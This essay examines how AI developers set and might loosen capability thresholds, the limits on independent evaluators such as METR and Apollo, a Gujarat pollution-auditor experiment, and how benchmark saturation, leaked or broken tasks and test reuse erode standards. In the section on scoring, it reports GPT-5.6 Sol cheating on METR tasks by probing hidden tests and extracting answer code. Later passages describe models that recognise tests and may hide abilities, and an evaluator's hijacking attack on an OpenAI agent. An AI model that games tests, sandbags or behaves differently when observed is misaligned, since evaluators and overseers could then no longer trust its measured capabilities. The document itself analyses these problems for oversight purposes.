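On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a plan to restrain the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a law for frontier developers. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants AI development to slow down enough to be safe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

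| | Anthropic's appendix | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anthropic | Developers across the industry | Frontier developers |
| When it applies | Anthropic is ahead, or all competitors are careful | A model is about to pass a shared capability threshold | A model passes a threshold without matching progress on safety |
| Who sets the threshold | Anthropic | Left open | A qualified government agency |
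| Who enforces it | Anthropic | Left open | Regulators, who could block training or release |

The two principles of OpenAI's plan are that there should be limits on how far AI can surpass people, and that developers should show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold. Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time" as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the plan, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

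That criticism is too harsh if someone other than the developer decides when to raise a limit, and on what evidence. Regulators routinely revise speed limits and drug doses, which still constrain people in the meantime. But as InfoCom noted, OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Without a rule for amending the limits, a developer could satisfy the first principle by becoming more confident.

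The reference to human capabilities also creates a moving baseline. People can do more with AI than they could before, and if that counts as growth in human capabilities, each new model could raise the limit for the next one. Setting the baseline at what people can do without AI would avoid this.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models, which it finds harder as models improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold. Settling those requirements now would fix part of the standard before developers had the models it applies to.

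To measure capability, OpenAI proposes perplexity in combination with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and lowering that minimum would loosen the limit.

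Perplexity is hard to use as a shared measure because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose another model gives the same passage the same overall probability, 1/16, but splits it into four tokens where the first used two. Its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicts the text no better. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its score. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

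Amodei would have a government agency set the thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, notes that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but does not suggest specific thresholds. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

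Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod" that keeps the automation of AI research from accelerating out of control. A fixed number of days is less open to interpretation than a finding that risk is acceptable. But the agency would still have to decide which models count as much more capable, and developers might try to present a large advance as several small ones.

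Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants in law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, Diario TI reported. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that one of these steps is delaying the initial training of its next model until January. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety or security, which Anthropic alone judges.

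The gap between 14 days and 60 fits the release game, in which a company can show more restraint if its competitors must match it. It also fits Amodei's argument that rules should be compulsory because a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its own promise to pause. A law would supply the penalty that such a promise lacked, and Congress, unlike a company's board, has no model of its own to release.

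Congress may not act. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Others want stricter rules. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", which suggests that thresholds modelled on it would be too lax from the start. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban would not loosen as a developer grew more confident in its safeguards, but somebody would still have to define superintelligence precisely enough to tell which models are illegal.

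## Do independent evaluators keep standards from slipping?

An outside evaluator has no release of its own to delay, so it should be free of the pressure that Karnofsky felt inside Anthropic. Whether it can keep a threshold in place depends on its job, which may be to run tests, review the developer's evidence, audit compliance with the framework, or decide whether the release goes ahead.

The invented developer's Release 3 solved 37 break-ins, which counts as 42 with the five-point allowance and exceeds the threshold of 40. Suppose the developer raises the threshold to 60 shortly before the release. An outside tester might get the model to solve 50 break-ins, but that would still count as only 55. A reviewer could object that nobody has shown 60 to be safe, but the developer could release the model anyway. An auditor would confirm that 42 is below 60 and that the board had approved the change.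 Even an evaluator with a veto would have to let Release 3 through if its contract required it to apply the developer's current threshold. A veto therefore protects a threshold only if the evaluator can also refuse changes to it.

### What evaluators can do now

Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. OpenAI named four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

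| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space, company hardware and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review one chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report | Material for a narrow investigation | Needs approval to publish |
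| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Look for models that covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected models and data | Needs confirmation before it publishes what employees say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records | Covers one training run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with selected models and results | Cannot publish results about models in internal use only |
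| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models in training | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these evaluators can veto a release. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. They have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, so they too depend on the developer's cooperation.

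METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. Such a joint assessment could supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's conditional promises require. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise, which helps readers judge how much weight to give those conclusions.

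Audits of compliance are rarer. Anthropic has a third party check each year whether it has kept its main procedural commitments, according to Williams and Freund. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four pilots examines whether the company follows its own safety practices. A Transluce assessment planned for early 2027 may come closer, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results affect its release decisions.

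### When outsiders disagreed with the developer

In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and corrected OpenAI's view of its own security. CAISI found two new flaws that at first seemed useless because of OpenAI's other protections, then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI described the episode in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, which led to further repairs.

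These evaluators increased protection without changing a threshold. OpenAI had little reason to resist, since a one-day repair is far less disruptive than a delayed release.

Anthropic has asked METR to review the arguments in its risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), based on both redacted and unredacted drafts, agrees that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, finds the evidence generally clear but says more analysis would help in places.

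METR was more critical of a different argument about Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

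The main survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 1%. At the top of the form, Anthropic told respondents that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and it labelled the table containing the main question as covering abilities "we don't expect to see".

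Anthropic reported that none of the employees in its survey believed the model met the threshold, but only after following up with five who had at first given a higher answer. METR learned from the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations.

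METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is better evidence than NASA's safe flights were, because many users were trying to automate their work and would have noticed if the model could do it. But METR describes it as evidence that appeared after the release, so Anthropic did not have it when deciding to release the model.

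METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published on 8 May, about three months after the launch. By then Anthropic had replaced the research threshold with a higher one. METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey, and recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1% chance". The review improved the public record but came too late to affect the release.

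METR also questioned the standard itself. It argued that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. In that case, ruling out full automation would not rule out the danger. An evaluator that only checked whether Anthropic had applied its policy correctly would have had no reason to raise this objection.

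After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI, but their access to the records was of limited use because they had too few people and too little time to read them. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

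### How independence can fail

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can influence the result without asking for anything improper, because the evaluator knows who decides on the next contract. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture might lose much more than an evaluation fee if it displeased Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

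Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. In thezvi's view, Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than evaluation. Non-profits with their own funding can more easily refuse poor terms. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would cover their own costs.

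Developers can also limit what an evaluator sees. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and that it selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These terms would probably make an employee hesitate to report a weakened test. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

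Staff had another reason to be careful with outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Even if the company is right, colleagues who believe the two men may tell evaluators less.

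Control over publication matters as much as access. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. By October, Anthropic had given up that veto for METR's risk assessments. It can now require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly as long as it does not reveal what they cover. This change strengthened the arrangement, and it came in the same week that Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

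Apollo's terms at OpenAI are less generous but still protect some unwelcome findings. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential.

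A developer may also ask for time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this in the principles it proposed for assessors. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the developer applied its threshold too leniently, because the public would then hear about the problem after the model was out.

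Evaluators usually judge developers against their current frameworks. If the board properly approved the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause, the yearly check of the company's procedures would find no breach. NASA's waivers would have passed a similar check. Evaluators could catch more if they assessed each release against both the current framework and the version in force when training began, and reported any difference in the results.

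### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its examiner. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have an auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory hired its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator.

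The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old rules. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

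Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors chose numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so a better choice of auditors cannot explain the result. The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters improved. Gujarat's regulator could punish violations, which presumably made factories reluctant to ignore a truthful report.

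This is unusually strong evidence, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But the researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. An AI industry that copied only central payment might benefit much less.

For AI, the payment rules would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and an independent body could pay the evaluators from it. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and their skills differ. Apollo studies deception and SecureBio studies biology, so a random draw could easily pick the wrong one. The body could instead choose among qualified evaluators and limit how many years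 in a row each works with the same developer.

Back-checks would suit results that a second team can reproduce. If an evaluator skews five results in a developer's favour, and each has a one in five chance of being re-examined, the chance that at least one is re-examined is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A second team could also have recounted Anthropic's survey and found the missing answer. It would find it harder to settle whether a safeguard reduces the risk enough, because experts may honestly disagree about that.

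Two differences limit the comparison further. The Gujarat auditors could take accurate readings and often reported false ones, while AI evaluators complain mostly that they cannot see enough. Better incentives for honesty do not give an evaluator more time on site or an unmonitored conversation with staff. The factories also could not change the legal limit for particulates. If a factory could have raised its own limit above its emissions, a truthful auditor would have reported that it complied.

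### Pledges, an accord and state bills

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, where they would work over time with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Within five weeks, Anthropic had started doing this with METR, although its other evaluators have narrower access.

OpenAI's first pilots, announced on 16 November, fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't see the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI's arrangement with METR is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. According to thezvi, the three dismissed researchers all regard the pilots as a retreat. OpenAI does give evaluators source code, training data and unreleased models, ITPro reports, and it expects to deepen the arrangements. For now, though, OpenAI's promise of outside scrutiny has weakened within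 about two months, much as promises about thresholds have.

OpenAI linked its pilots to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of six companies signed this voluntary document on 29 September, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA, and reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and face a lopsided balance of power. Under the accord, a company could choose a friendly evaluator, grant it little access and still claim to have kept its pledge.

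State legislators have proposed more formal roles for auditors. The table compares these roles with the voluntary arrangements and describes the two California bills as introduced in 2025.

| Arrangement | Form | Power over reporting | Power over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Voluntary, under way | Strong, subject to narrow redactions | None |
| OpenAI's four pilots | Voluntary, short-term | Partial, and different for each evaluator | None |
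| White House accord | Voluntary | Left to each company | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Annual audits | None from an audit alone |
| California SB 813 | State bill | Private bodies would certify developers | Indirect, through the standard for certification |
| California AB 1405 | State bill | The state would register auditors and take complaints | None |

Annual audits, as in SB 315, would prevent a developer from dropping its evaluator after a bad report and going without one. But a developer can release several models between audits. If the auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework, the developer could still pass by loosening the framework first.

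SB 813 comes closest to giving outsiders power over the threshold. As introduced, it would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to set standards for acceptable risk and certify AI developers that met them. A certified developer would have gained protection in some lawsuits over harm, and a body could have withdrawn its certificate from a developer that fell short. Certification was voluntary, so a developer could still have released a model that failed. Developers could also have sought out the most lenient certifier, the problem that random assignment addressed in Gujarat. The more modest AB 1405 would make it easier to identify auditors and report their misconduct.

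The law that Amodei proposed in November would back an evaluator's findings with a veto. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its existing power to request an outside review for the August 2026 Risk Report, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

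## Can a fixed set of tests keep the standard constant?

An evaluator can tell whether a standard has moved only if results from different releases are comparable. The obvious way to ensure this is to run the same tests on every release, with the same scoring rules and threshold. If the invented developer does this with its 100 simulated break-ins, the rise from 12 solved to 48 must come from the models. If it then releases, without extra safeguards, a model that solves 50, anyone who knows that the threshold is 40 can see that the standard has loosened.

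A fixed set of tests doesn't guarantee a constant standard, because a score of 40 one year may not indicate the same ability as a score of 40 the next. Tests become too easy, their answers leak, some of their tasks turn out to be broken, and models learn to recognise the tests.

### Tests that become too easy

Saturation does not loosen a gate by itself. With a threshold of 40, a model that solves 96 of the 100 break-ins still needs safeguards. But once every new model scores above the threshold, the test can no longer rule out the danger for any of them. This happened with Anthropic's tests of AI research before the company turned to staff surveys and judgement.

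Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. They took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divided it by SE, the size of gap that chance could easily produce:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S is close to 1 when chance could explain the whole gap. For example, S is 0.92 on a 100-task benchmark where the best score is 96% and the fifth-best is 93%. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, the team's threshold for saturation.

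That count is rough. The team treated a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full 100 tasks, S in the example would be 0.42. When the team used the full task counts for all the benchmarks, the benchmarks' ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The index can also flag a benchmark on which the top models are all stuck at a low score.

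Larger benchmarks and those written by experts were less saturated. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the difference could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy helps.

### Leaked and faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task describes a fault in open-source software for a model to repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older tasks and removing the bad ones.

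Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. Its o3 model had not solved these 138 tasks consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each task. Many of the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, for example by requiring a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that the instructions left out. If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave the test little room to measure further improvement.

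OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a detail that the model, in its reasoning, recalled from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training. OpenAI did not measure how much this raised their scores.

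OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited that benchmark, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher estimate because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

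Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. Some hidden tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the software's record of past changes.

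These errors matter for release decisions because OpenAI uses coding evaluations in its safety decisions, including those under the Preparedness Framework. An audit can also introduce bias. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only tasks that its model often failed, so it would mostly find faults that lower scores. A developer that repairs a release test should also check a sample of the tasks its models pass.

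### One set of attempts, three results

A different scoring rule can change a result even when the tasks and the model's attempts stay the same. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

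| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

If a framework required stronger safeguards at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under the standard rule and above it under the other two. The standard rule also puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

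None of these rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if the model could have done the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a hidden answer is a skill that matters for cyberattacks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, and long tasks are the most informative for a capable model.

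METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. A developer could therefore shift the result by editing a sentence in the instructions, without changing the tasks or the scoring rule.

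### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A fixed set of tests probably becomes easier to recognize over time, because descriptions of its tasks spread online and later models learn from them.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because they may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot settle whether they have, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

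Recognition is especially troublesome because it softens both kinds of threshold, whereas other faults soften one and tighten the other.

| What goes wrong | Test of dangerous ability | Test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or attacks leak into training | Scores too high, so the gate is stricter | Scores too high, so the gate is softer |
| Scoring marks good results as failures | Scores too low, so the gate is softer | Scores too low, so the gate is stricter |
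| The model recognises the test | It may hide its ability, so the gate is softer | It may behave better than usual, so the gate is softer |

### How reuse wears out a test

A test can lose its validity even if all its tasks are sound and none has leaked. Each time a developer sees a score and adjusts its model, the developer learns a little about those particular tasks. This information accumulates from one attempt to the next, unlike the luck that can help a model pass a gate when it is tested repeatedly.

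Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions with secret answers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject repeatedly submits random answers and learns only the total score, which is typically about four points away from 50. Whenever a set scores below 50, he reverses every answer in it, so a 46 becomes a 54. After 25 submissions, he takes the most common answer to each question across these sets and gets about 66 right. After 100 submissions he gets about 79, but he would still score about 50 on a new test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions can double it.

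Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how many test items such a series of decisions requires. If a developer chooses all m versions of its model before it sees any score, the number of items grows only with the logarithm of m. To measure every version within a margin τ, with a chance of at most δ that any of the m scores is further off, it is enough to have

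n = ln(2m/δ) / (2τ²)

With a margin of five points and a 5% chance of error, a fixed set needs about 740 tasks to test one version, 1,200 to test ten and 1,660 to test a hundred, provided that no version depends on earlier scores. If versions do depend on earlier scores, the safe course is to write new tasks for each one, and the total grows in proportion to the number of versions or slightly faster. Ten versions then need about 12,000 tasks, and a hundred need 166,000. Few developers could write that many realistic break-in tasks.

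In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated what happens when an analyst reuses a test set. They generated random data in which no variable could predict the outcome, with 10,000 cases for training and 10,000 for testing. The analyst looked for variables that seemed linked to the outcome in both sets and combined the 500 most promising to predict it. The true accuracy of these predictions was 50%, but their accuracy on the reused test set was more than 63%.

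Their solution is a reusable holdout, in which a program stands between the analyst and the hidden test set. If a model scores about the same on the training set and the hidden set, the program confirms only that. If the scores differ, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it gives no more answers. In the simulation, this prevented the false result. A release test could work similarly if a developer tuned its models on an open suite and an evaluator checked whether the scores on a hidden suite agreed. Blum and Hardt propose the simpler method of publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

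In practice, reusing tests has done much less damage than the theory allows. Researchers built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks after years of competition on the old ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that for each point models had gained on the old tests, they gained more than a point on the new ones. Overfitting should have made the gains smaller on the new tests, so accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder.

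Dwork and colleagues also cited competitions on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study of about a hundred of those competitions found little overfitting.

AI developers may be more exposed to harm from test reuse than the competitors on those benchmarks, because they see separate scores for many abilities. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, in which feedback on several criteria led to more inflated scores and more false winners. It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary development. For now, there is better evidence of harm from leaked tasks than from reuse.

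### Replacing the tests without moving the threshold

A developer eventually has to replace its test suite, and the ImageNet experiment shows how easily this can change the standard. The researchers tried to follow the original method but still produced a harder test. When they selected images by a different rule, accuracy fell by only 3%. A pass mark copied from the old test would therefore have set a different standard on each version of the new one.

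A developer can avoid this by running the old and new test suites on the same models. Suppose it requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 60% of its old suite. It writes a harder suite and runs both on four existing models.

| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 24% |
| B | 55% | 37% |
| C | 65% | 47% |
| D | 80% | 66% |

The old threshold of 60% lies halfway between the scores of models B and C on the old suite. The equivalent threshold on the new suite is 42%, halfway between their scores there. If the developer kept the threshold at 60%, a model would not trigger the safeguards until it could solve about 75% of the old suite, so the standard would be looser even though the published number was the same. Lowering the threshold to 42% looks like a large change but keeps the standard constant.

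The developer can check the link by leaving out one model and predicting its result. From models A and C, it would expect model B to score about 38% on the new suite, close to the actual 37%. With 100 tasks in each suite, chance alone moves a score by about five points either way, so the developer would be wise to use more than four models and set the threshold a little below 42%.

If the old models are no longer available, evaluators can use tasks that appear in both suites to convert the old threshold to the new suite. Suppose the suites share 20 tasks, and past models at the old threshold of 60% solved half of them. If new models that solve half of the shared tasks also solve 42% of the new suite, the equivalent threshold on the new suite is 42%.

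This works only if the shared tasks stay secret. If they leak, and new models solve 60% of them instead of the 50% they would have solved otherwise, then a new model that solves half is weaker than its score suggests. It might solve only 33% of the new suite, and the developer would set the new threshold at 33%. That lower threshold is stricter if the suite measures a dangerous ability, but more lenient if it tests safeguards, because models need a lower score to pass.

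### Putting many tests on one scale

Item response theory, which examiners developed for school and entrance tests, extends this method to many tests at once. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both from the results. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, applies the same idea to its Epoch Capabilities Index, with AI models as the candidates and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they did take.

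The formula gives the same result as the table. If a is 1, a model that solves 60% of the old suite has an ability 0.41 above that suite's difficulty. The new suite is 0.73 harder, so the model's ability is 0.32 below the new suite's difficulty, and P is 42%.

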